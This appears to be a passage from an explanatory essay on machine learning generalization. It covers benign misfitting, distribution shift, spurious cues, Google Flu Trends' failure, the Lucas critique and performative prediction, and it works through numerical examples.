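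Wilson's evidence that other methods can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well is convincing, since linear regression does so. His claim that long-standing theory explains the success of neural networks needs qualifying. A compression bound can certify that a trained network will predict well, but it doesn't explain why training found a compressible network or why simple hypotheses suit real data. Wilson cites evidence that networks tend to learn simple patterns and that natural data tend to follow them, and suggests that in larger networks the simple solutions take up more of the space that training explores. He says it is an open question why this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

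### A case where the exact fit is the wrong one

Harmless interpolation depends on weak directions that absorb the noise without absorbing much of the signal. When there are too few training cases for this, an exact fit can be a poor choice even if the outcomes contain no noise. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives an example with a single training case.

Each case has one signal input with variance 100 and 1,000 nuisance inputs with variance 1. The outcome is exactly the signal input divided by 10. In the training case, the signal input is 10, so the outcome is 1, and the squares of the nuisance inputs add up to 1,000. The learning algorithm has no information about which input carries the signal. It starts with all coefficients at zero and takes one gradient descent step of size η, which makes each coefficient η times the corresponding input.

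On the training case, the prediction is η times the sum of the squared inputs, or 1,100η, so

Train(η) = (1,100η − 1)²

On a new case with outcome y, the signal contributes 100ηy to the prediction. The nuisance inputs contribute a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1,000η². The outcome has variance 1, so

True(η) = (100η − 1)² + 1,000η²

| Step size η | Prediction on the training case | Training error | True error |
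|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/1,100 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 2/1,100 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5/1,100 | 5 | 16 | 0.32 |
| 10/1,100 | 10 | 81 | 0.09 |
| 20/1,100 | 20 | 361 | 1.00 |

The exact fit is hardly better than always predicting 0. The best step makes the prediction on the training case ten times too large, but reduces the true error to about 0.09. Ranade and Sahai call this *benign misfitting*, which means that the true error is low but the training error is higher than that of always predicting 0.

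The exact fit relies too heavily on the nuisance inputs. They account for 1,000 of the 1,100 units of squared input, so they produce 10/11 of the prediction on the training case and the signal produces only 1/11. On a new case the nuisance inputs have unrelated values, so their contribution averages zero and the prediction is about 1/11 of what it should be. To give the signal its proper weight, the learner has to make all the coefficients about ten times as large, which also increases the nuisance contribution on the training case by the same factor.

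In Ranade and Sahai's physical interpretation, about 1,000 noisy sensors respond to a quantity with variance 1. Each sensor has a noise variance of about 10, and nobody knows how strongly or in which direction it responds. Someone takes one set of reference readings when the quantity is known to be 1. A natural way to estimate a new value is to multiply each sensor's new reading by its reference reading and average the products. The old and new noise are unrelated, so their products average out and the estimate is good. Applying the same method to the reference readings multiplies each sensor's noise by itself. These squares average about 10, so the estimate is about 11 instead of 1.

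A hypothesis that used only the signal input would have no error on the training case or on new ones. But one case does not reveal which direction is the signal, because for any possible signal direction, a mirror-image direction would have produced the same training case. Ranade and Sahai show that a learner that adjusts its coefficients to favour one of the two loses more if it is wrong than it gains if it is right. So with no reason to favour either, the learner does best with coefficients proportional to the training case.

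More data removes the conflict. In the paper's version with n training cases, d nuisance inputs and a signal of variance γ, the true error is d/(d + γ²n) for the best of these hypotheses and d(d + n)/(d + γn)² for the exact fit. The table uses the same values as before, γ = 100 and d = 1,000.

| Training cases | True error, exact fit | True error, best hypothesis | Training error, best hypothesis |
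|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.091 | 81 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0010 | 0.0098 |

The exact fit starts to predict well when n is well above d/γ, which is 10 here, while the best hypothesis only needs n well above d/γ², which is 0.1. With 50,000 nuisance inputs, the exact fit needs 500 cases to reach a true error of 0.25, compared with about 15 for the best hypothesis. Benign overfitting requires r₀/n to be small, which amounts to n being much larger than d/γ, so benign misfitting occurs where that condition fails.

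Here the nuisance inputs have shrunk the exact fit too much, so the learner should multiply it by ten, which is the reverse of Stein's shrinkage.

### How far the result reaches

Ranade and Sahai prove the result for linear hypotheses built from the training cases, which gradient descent produces if it starts from zero. They extend it to all linear hypotheses when nothing is known about the signal's direction. Someone who knew the signal was in the first input could use that input alone and fit both old and new cases perfectly.

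The design is also artificial. Every training case has the same signal value, and the nuisance inputs of different training cases are exactly perpendicular, whereas new cases are random, so the same-source assumption fails in this version. Ranade and Sahai report that the conflict persists in a companion paper where training and new cases come from one distribution.

Nonlinear methods can avoid this. One such method splits the training cases into groups, fits a linear hypothesis to each group, and predicts the median of their answers. On any training case, only the hypothesis from that case's own group overshoots badly, so it has little effect on the median.

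How well the exact fit predicts also depends on the loss. It predicts amounts poorly, but it does as well as the best step if someone needs to know only whether the new outcome will be positive or negative. Multiplying all the coefficients by ten does not change the sign of any prediction, so the two give the same answers, and both are wrong about 10 percent of the time.

### What a training error can tell us

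These examples don't contradict the theorems that support the best-fit rule, because fitting a family with 1,001 coefficients to one training case is far outside the range the theorems cover. Outside that range, training error helps us judge how well a model will predict only if we also consider the method's inductive bias.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on that bias. They trained the same image network on CIFAR-10, changing only the scale of its random starting parameters. With a plain version of gradient descent and small steps, the network reached at least 99.5 percent accuracy on the training images at every scale, but its average accuracy on test images was 85.0 percent at the smallest scale and 58.6 percent at the largest. Extending the training to 5,000 passes through the data left the gap essentially unchanged.

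The gap was only about four percentage points with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. It disappeared under a standard, well-tuned recipe with larger steps and a penalty on large parameters, and test accuracy rose to 94.2 percent. So the training procedure can strongly affect which exact fit a network reaches.

This result is in tension with Wilson's view that the training algorithm's biases probably play only a minor role. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fitted the data, and the resulting predictions were competitive with those of ordinary training. The two results are compatible, because random draws also have to come from some distribution, and the scale of that distribution is itself a bias. Even 58.6 percent accuracy is far better than the 10 percent expected from guessing, so the network's architecture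 must also contribute a useful bias.

Training error can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model. It could not separate the networks that scored 85.0 and 58.6 percent on new images, and choosing by it would have picked the worse step in Ranade and Sahai's example. Testing on held-out cases from the same source as the cases to be predicted would have identified the better choice both times.

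## When the future differs from the past

Held-out cases can reveal a bad choice of model only if they come from the same source as the cases to be predicted, and people often have no such cases. For example, when a hospital buys a new scanner or a competitor opens next to a shop, the existing data describe conditions that no longer exist. This difference between the source of the past data and that of the cases to be predicted is called *distribution shift*.

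No amount of past data can rule out a shift. If two worlds have the same source up to today, and the source changes tomorrow in only one of them, every possible record up to today is equally probable in both, so no record favours either. Goodman's puzzle about emeralds has the same structure, but customers, diseases and markets do change. Makridakis and colleagues write that early business forecasters wrongly assumed past patterns would stay constant.

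### What can differ

Sometimes the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. Suppose an outcome is exactly the square of x, and an analyst fits a straight line to cases with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, with an expected squared error of about 0.006. If future cases have x spread evenly between 2 and 3, the same line has an expected squared error of about 17.3. A parabola fitted to the old cases would have predicted the new ones perfectly. Changed inputs do the most harm when the model family does not include the true relation, or when the data are too noisy or too few to determine predictions at unfamiliar inputs, as with the fourth-degree polynomial at x = 5.

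In other cases the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Someone of a given age, job and schooling may earn a different wage after a recession than a similar person earned before it. More data from before the recession would only give a more precise estimate of the old relation. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) write in *Data Curation Matters* that such changes are far more common in tables of facts about people and businesses than in images, because important variables are missing from the tables or economic conditions change.

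A record can also be unrepresentative from the start. Suppose that every investment fund gains 20 percent or loses 10 percent each year with equal probability, for an average return of 5 percent. Half of the funds that lose money close, and the database drops them. Of 1,000 funds, it then shows 500 gains and 250 losses, for an average return of 10 percent. Every entry is correct, and a larger database would show the same 10 percent more precisely, but a new investor should expect an average of 5 percent.

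Researchers sometimes create this problem deliberately, to get enough examples of something rare. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that selects clinical notes for study because they are likely to mention drug abuse. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of the notes that mention it and 10 percent of the others. If half of the selected notes mention it, 90 percent of the flags on those notes are right. If only 5 percent of ordinary notes do, about 32 percent of the flags on them are right.

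Rare events can be missing from a record simply because it is short. An insurer pays £2 million in an ordinary year and £500 million in a year with a great flood, which has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Fifty years of records have about a 61 percent chance of containing no such flood, in which case the average recorded payment would be £2 million, although the expected payment is about £7 million. The same-source assumption can hold here, and Hoeffding's inequality shows how uncertain the average is, because payments that vary this much give it a margin of about £96 million. Economists face a similar difficulty with recessions. According to Makridakis and colleagues, *Business Week* reported at the end of 2007 that only 2 of 34 forecasters expected a recession in 2008.

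### How much the error can rise

Let P be the source of the past cases and F the source of the future ones. The *past error* of a hypothesis is its expected loss on cases from P, and its *future error* is its expected loss on cases from F. The *total-variation distance* between the sources is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. It equals

TV(P, F) = ½ × Σ |F(z) − P(z)|

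where the sum covers all possible cases z. The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then

Future(h) ≤ Past(h) + TV(P, F)

The proof starts from the difference between the two errors:

Future(h) − Past(h) = Σ ℓ(h, z) × (F(z) − P(z))

Cases less probable under F than under P can only lower this sum. Every other case adds at most F(z) − P(z), because the loss is at most 1, and these differences add up to the total-variation distance.

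The past error is unknown, but the guarantee for the best-fit rule puts an upper limit on it. More past data shrinks the margin in that guarantee but does not change the distance between the past and future sources. Nobody can measure that distance without information about future cases.

The distance also counts every difference between the sources, even those that don't matter for the predictions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes refined bounds that count only some of the differences in the inputs. These bounds add a term, the combined error of the single hypothesis that does best on both sources together. If this term is large, no hypothesis does well on both, and training on past cases alone can't produce a good one for the future. Estimating the term usually requires some future cases with known outcomes.

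### A passing cue and a stable cause

Suppose a record contains two yes-or-no clues to an outcome. One is a temporary cue that has agreed with the outcome 95 percent of the time, and the other is a stable cause that has agreed with it 85 percent of the time. Their errors are independent. Conditions then change, and the cue agrees with the outcome only half the time, while the cause is as reliable as before.

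Choosing by best fit will almost certainly select the cue, which has about a 99 percent chance of fitting better than the cause even with only 100 cases. Combining the two does not improve the fit, because the cue has been right 77 percent of the time when they disagree, so the best combination always follows the cue. Held-out data from the same record would also favour the cue.

| Hypothesis | Past error | Limit on future error | Future error |
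|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Follow the cause | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The distance between the two sources is 0.45, which is how much the cue's reliability falls. The bound is exact for the cue but far too pessimistic for the cause, and it ranks the two in the wrong order.

Following the cue can be reasonable. If conditions change with probability q, a value the record does not contain, the cue's expected accuracy is 0.95 − 0.45q, which exceeds the cause's 0.85 if q is below about 0.22. Someone making one forecast tomorrow might reasonably use the cue, but someone building a system to run for ten years probably should not.

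*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a harsher version in which the shape of an image determines its label and colour is a temporary cue. The simulation varied the probability that colour agreed with the label in the training data from 0.5 to 0.98, then reversed it in the test data, so 0.98 became 0.02. As colour became more reliable in training, the best-fitting model's training accuracy rose towards 99 percent and its test accuracy fell to 14 percent. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85 percent throughout. Colour alone would have scored 2 percent after the reversal, so the best-fitting model must still have used shape to some extent.

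Cues of this kind arise easily when researchers combine data from several sources. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake news dataset, treats each article as a combination of content that bears on its truth and the publisher's habits of style and formatting. If the true and false articles come from different publishers, a classifier can score very well by recognising the publisher. Held-out articles from the same dataset share this pattern, so the test score does not reveal the problem.

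### When more history hurts

Gradual change can make old data harmful. Suppose a quantity rises by 0.1 at every step, and each observation has independent noise with variance 1. A forecaster who does not know about the rise predicts the next value using the average of the last n observations, which is the constant that fits them best.

Averaging reduces the variance from noise to 1/n. But the average describes the middle of the period, which is (n + 1)/2 steps before the one to be predicted, so it is too low by 0.05 × (n + 1). The expected squared distance between the forecast and the true next value is therefore

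1/n + 0.0025 × (n + 1)²

| Observations averaged | Error from noise | Error from old data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 25.50 | 25.51 |

Averaging the latest five or six observations works best here, and averaging 100 is far worse than using only the latest one. The best number depends on how fast the quantity changes. If it rose ten times more slowly, the best number would be about 27.

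More history hurts in this example because the family contains only constants. A straight line fitted to all 100 observations would have an expected squared error of only about 0.04, because it would use the old data to estimate the rise. But the line is reliable only if the rise continues at the same rate. A short average is less accurate when the trend is steady, but it recovers within a few steps if the trend stops or reverses.

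### Does accuracy before a shift predict accuracy after it?

A shift can reverse the ranking of two hypotheses, as it did with the cue and the cause. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how often this happens in practice. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested each one on new cases from the training source and on cases from a changed source. The changed sources included new photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as the originals, satellite images from later years, and wildlife pictures from cameras in new places.

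They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. They measured how closely the points followed a straight line using R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. R² was above 0.99 for the newly collected photographs and 0.98 for the satellite images. For the wildlife pictures, it was 0.88 among models first trained on another large image collection and 0.54 among those trained from scratch. Neural networks and much older methods, such as copying the label of the nearest training case, followed the same line.

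Models often did considerably worse on the changed source, but those that had been more accurate before the shift were usually more accurate after it. Choosing a model by its accuracy on held-out data can therefore work well even when that accuracy overstates how well the model will do after a shift. The high values of R² partly reflect the wide range of models, from poor to excellent. The best few, which are the ones people choose between, could change places without lowering R² much.

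Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one, models looked for breast cancer in tissue images from a new hospital. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the old hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at the new one. In the two-hospital experiment described earlier, by contrast, the average loss was small.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real data sets in which the models that did better before the shift did worse after it. They warn that in such cases, selecting models by their accuracy before the shift will necessarily miss the ones that do best after it. The example of the cue and the cause shows how this pattern can arise. Suppose models differ only in how often they follow the cue instead of the cause. A model that follows the cue in a share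 s of cases has a past accuracy of 85 + 10s percent and a future accuracy of 85 − 35s percent, so it loses 3.5 percentage points after the shift for each point it gains before it. If the models differ instead in how accurately they read both clues, their past and future accuracies will rise together.

### Noisy labels and changes of provenance

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation between accuracy before and after a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a temporary cue to the label. When they gave many of the images wrong labels and trained the networks to fit every label, the networks with higher accuracy before the shift had lower accuracy after it. The relation was positive with correct labels, and positive but weaker when training on the wrong labels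 stopped before an exact fit.

They explain the reversal by nuisance features, which are inputs unrelated to the label. A model has to use these features to memorise wrong labels, so a shift that changes them disturbs its predictions. In their simulations, more training data raised accuracy before the shift but lowered it afterwards, because a larger data set contains more wrong labels to memorise.

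This makes benign overfitting less reassuring. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak inputs, the exact fit was harmless only because those inputs had a variance of 0.0001. If a shift raised that variance to 0.01, the total error would rise from about 1.02σ² to about 2.01σ², while the error of least squares on the strong input alone would not change.

Tan and colleagues studied *provenance shift*, a change in the relation between a record's source and its outcome. They trained models to classify texts from two sources. In the training data, one of the two outcomes was four times as common in one source as in the other, and they reversed this in the test data. A model that predicted the outcome from the source alone would have been right 80 percent of the time before the reversal and 20 percent after it.

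They measured each model's accuracy on the group of texts where it did worst. When they repeated the training with different random settings, this accuracy before the shift did not predict the same accuracy afterward. The size of the shift predicted it much better (R² between 0.86 and 0.97). Repeated runs of the same method tend to have similar accuracies before a shift, which leaves little variation to predict from. The finding is therefore compatible with Miller and colleagues' results for a wide range of models, but it is a serious problem for anyone choosing among several good ones.

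A strong correlation can also mislead. Mattioli and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, after converting each row of a table into text and then into a list of numbers. Many of these models gave the same answer for everybody. These models all have the same accuracy, so they fall at a single point on the plot. A line through that point and a few others can have a high R² without showing that accuracy carries over from one source to another.

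### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a fitted model failing when conditions changed. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Official figures took a week or two to appear, but Google could count searches within a day. Its engineers compared the 50 million most common searches with the official figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. Searches about high-school basketball also matched well, because it is played in flu season, and the engineers had to remove them.

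*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the original model's weekly estimates with the official figures.

| Area | R² in the fitting period | R² in later use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| New York City | 0.89 | 0.03 |

Most of the fall came from the swine flu pandemic, which reached the United States in the spring of 2009, outside the usual flu season. The model had done reasonably well until then, but nationally it detected about 3 percent of the additional doctor visits in the first wave. Its engineers then revised it with data from the pandemic, and the new version fitted the past even better, with an R² of 0.94.

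In the winter of 2012 to 2013, Google's revised flu model estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.6 percent of doctor visits at the peak, compared with an official figure of 6.1 percent. Its weekly estimates still had an R² of 0.90 that season, because R² measures how closely two series rise and fall together and is unaffected by a constant exaggeration. That made R² a poor measure for a health service that needed to know how many patients to expect. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and Google closed the flu service in 2015.

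Several of these problems may have contributed to the errors in Google's flu estimates. Searching 50 million queries for the best matches risks overfitting. The past data contained no case like the pandemic. The relation between searches and illness also changed, because news reports led healthy people to search for flu and Google kept altering its search engine. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) mentions 86 reported changes to the search engine in June and July 2012 alone, and concludes that declining accuracy over time played a major role in the errors of 2011 to 2012. Researchers can't separate these causes completely because Google never published the full list of search terms.

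Gigerenzer (2023) reports in *Psychological AI* that a much simpler rule forecast flu better than Google Flu Trends. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the last observed week's, which is the average of the last n observations with n equal to 1. From 2007 to 2015, its average error was 9 percent of the true value, compared with 20 percent for Google Flu Trends. Gigerenzer also describes a later comparison in which no machine-learning model beat the rule at forecasting one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three or four weeks ahead.

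The search data were still useful. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that earlier critics judged Google's estimates against final official figures, although the first official figures for a week are incomplete and later revised. Google's errors were larger than those of the first official figures. But when Kandula and Shaman corrected the estimates each week with a model fitted to recent figures, the average squared error fell by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in the bad season of 2012 to 2013, making the estimates more accurate than the first official figures.

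*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar result. Its model constantly updated the relation between searches and illness, and adding the search data reduced the average error by 16.0 to 52.7 percent, depending on how much recent history the model used. Google Flu Trends therefore failed less because of the search data than because it kept the old relation fixed for years. This judgment benefits from hindsight, though, since both corrections came after the errors were known.

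### Acting on a fitted model

A shift can also come from the people who use the model. Suppose a shop charges £10 for a product in ordinary weeks and £14 in holiday weeks, when demand is high. Weekly sales follow the formula

sales = 100 + 60 × (1 in a holiday week, 0 otherwise) − 5 × (price − 10)

The shop sells 100 units in ordinary weeks and 140 in holiday weeks. Someone who has only the prices and sales will find that the line sales = 10 × price fits every week exactly. It will also predict future sales exactly, as long as the shop keeps its pricing policy. If the manager raises the price to £14 in an ordinary week, the line predicts sales of 140, but the shop will sell only 80.

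The fitted line estimates how much the shop sells in weeks when the price happens to be £14. The manager needs to know how much it would sell if someone set the price to £14, which is a question about causes. Recording the holidays would not be enough, because the price has always been high in holiday weeks and low in others, so the manager cannot use these data to separate the effect of price from the effect of holidays. This is why the difference between explaining and predicting, which Shmueli emphasised, matters in practice.

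In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas applied a similar argument to government policy. His point, now known as the *Lucas critique*, was that a relation estimated under one policy may depend on what people expect under that policy, so a new policy can change it. The standard illustration is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

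with everything in percentage points. For years, inflation varies around 2 percent and people expect 2 percent, so the data fit the line

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

According to the line, raising inflation to 6 percent will lower unemployment to 4 percent. That works at first, but once people come to expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 percent and inflation remains higher than before. The original data could not have shown this because expectations never changed during the period they cover.

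A relation fitted to past data may still be a good enough guide after policy changes if expectations change slowly or have little influence. Lucas did not show that every such relation breaks down, and only evidence about how people respond can settle whether a particular one does.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes publishing a forecast is enough to change the outcome. Makridakis and colleagues give the example of a central bank that forecasts a rise in house prices and then raises interest rates in response, so that prices rise less than it forecast. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* and set out a general theory of it. The source of future cases becomes a function of the model in use. If D(h) is the source that results from using hypothesis h, the error that matters is

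E ℓ(h, z), where z comes from D(h)

The usual response to a wrong forecast is to refit the model to the latest data. Suppose that house prices would rise by 8 percent without a forecast, and that each percentage point in the forecast leads to measures that lower the rise by half a point:

actual rise = 8 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 8 percent leads to a rise of 4 percent. The next forecast is therefore 4, which leads to a rise of 6, and a forecast of 6 leads to a rise of 5. The forecasts eventually settle at 5⅓ percent, which is correct when published. If the response is three times as strong, so that each point in the forecast lowers the rise by 1.5 points, the errors grow with each refit. The outcomes run 8, −4, 14, −13 and so on, although a forecast of 3.2 percent would have been right. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles down if the source of the data reacts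 weakly enough to the model and the loss function has suitable properties.

A forecast can also be accurate because it caused the outcome. Suppose that 10 percent of a group of borrowers would default on their loans at the ordinary interest rate, and that the lender charges more when it predicts more defaults, so that

default rate = 0.10 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

Suppose a model predicts that 20 percent of a group of borrowers will default, the lender charges them higher interest rates because of that prediction, and exactly 20 percent default. The model is perfect by the usual measures, but the higher rates caused half of the defaults.

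Regret guarantees for forecasters who weight methods by their records do not remove this difficulty, because they compare each method's losses on the events that occurred. They do not show what would have occurred if the forecaster had followed another method from the beginning.

### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest precaution is to test a model on later data instead of on cases drawn at random from the whole record. In the example of the rising quantity, if someone fits a constant to a random selection of the last 100 observations and tests it on the others, the average squared error will be about 9.4. The expected squared error for the next observation, including its noise, is about 26.5. Testing on the latest observations would give a figure much closer to 26.5. Testing on later data still assumes that the next change will resemble those already in the record. Google's engineers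 tested their model on a later flu season, but that season was ordinary, and the model passed.

Another remedy is to discount old data, by dropping observations past a certain age or by reducing their weight gradually. In the same example, multiplying the weight of each observation by 0.7 for every step into the past gives an expected squared error of 0.29, the same as averaging the last five or six. Discounting assumes that recent conditions are a better guide than older ones, and it reduces precision when nothing has changed. In Gigerenzer's examples, a neighbour's report that a new car broke down should hardly affect a buyer who has records of several hundred such cars, but if a neighbour's child has just been attacked by a crocodile in the local river, a parent should ignore the river's long record of safety. Discounting also removes rare events from the record, so an insurer that uses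 only the last ten years of data may leave out the last flood.

If the data come from several settings, one can look for relations that hold in all of them. Suppose that in a second setting the passing cue agrees with the outcome 80 percent of the time and the cause still does so 85 percent of the time. Given equal amounts of data from both settings, the best-fit rule will still choose the cue, which is right 87.5 percent of the time on average. A rule that chooses the hypothesis with the best accuracy in its worst setting will choose the cause. As *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) explains, this approach has to assume that some statistical relation stays the same in the new setting, because there are no data from it. The cause was reliable in two settings, but it may not be in a third.

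Methods that look for stable relations have had mixed results. Tan and colleagues compared the best-fit rule with 17 alternatives on three collections of texts. After the shift, the best-fit rule averaged 57 percent accuracy on the groups where it did worst. Most of the methods designed to find stable relations scored between 56 and 60 percent. The two best methods, at 64 and 65 percent, simply repeated or discarded training cases until the outcomes were equally common in both sources. These methods can be used only if someone has recorded where each case came from and guessed that the source was the misleading cue.

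It also helps to monitor the inputs, which usually become available before the outcomes do. In the example of the cue and the cause, the two clues agreed in 81.5 percent of past cases but agree in only 50 percent after the change. Someone who notices this knows that something is wrong before seeing any outcomes, but can't tell from the inputs alone which clue has become unreliable.

Forecasters can also be more honest about how uncertain they are. Makridakis and colleagues report that ranges from two standard methods, meant to contain the outcome 95 percent of the time, contained it as little as 76.8 percent of the time. They think this is mainly because the methods assume their own model is correct. Wider ranges based on past forecast errors avoid that assumption, but they assume future errors will be about as large as past ones.

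An experiment is usually the best remedy for someone who intends to intervene. The shop could set its price by coin toss for some weeks, which would break the link between high prices and holidays and show that each extra pound lowers sales by five units. Applying this result to a permanent price change assumes that customers respond to it as they do to a temporary one. If they postpone purchases during the expensive weeks of the trial, the experiment will exaggerate the effect of a lasting increase, for the reason Lucas gave.
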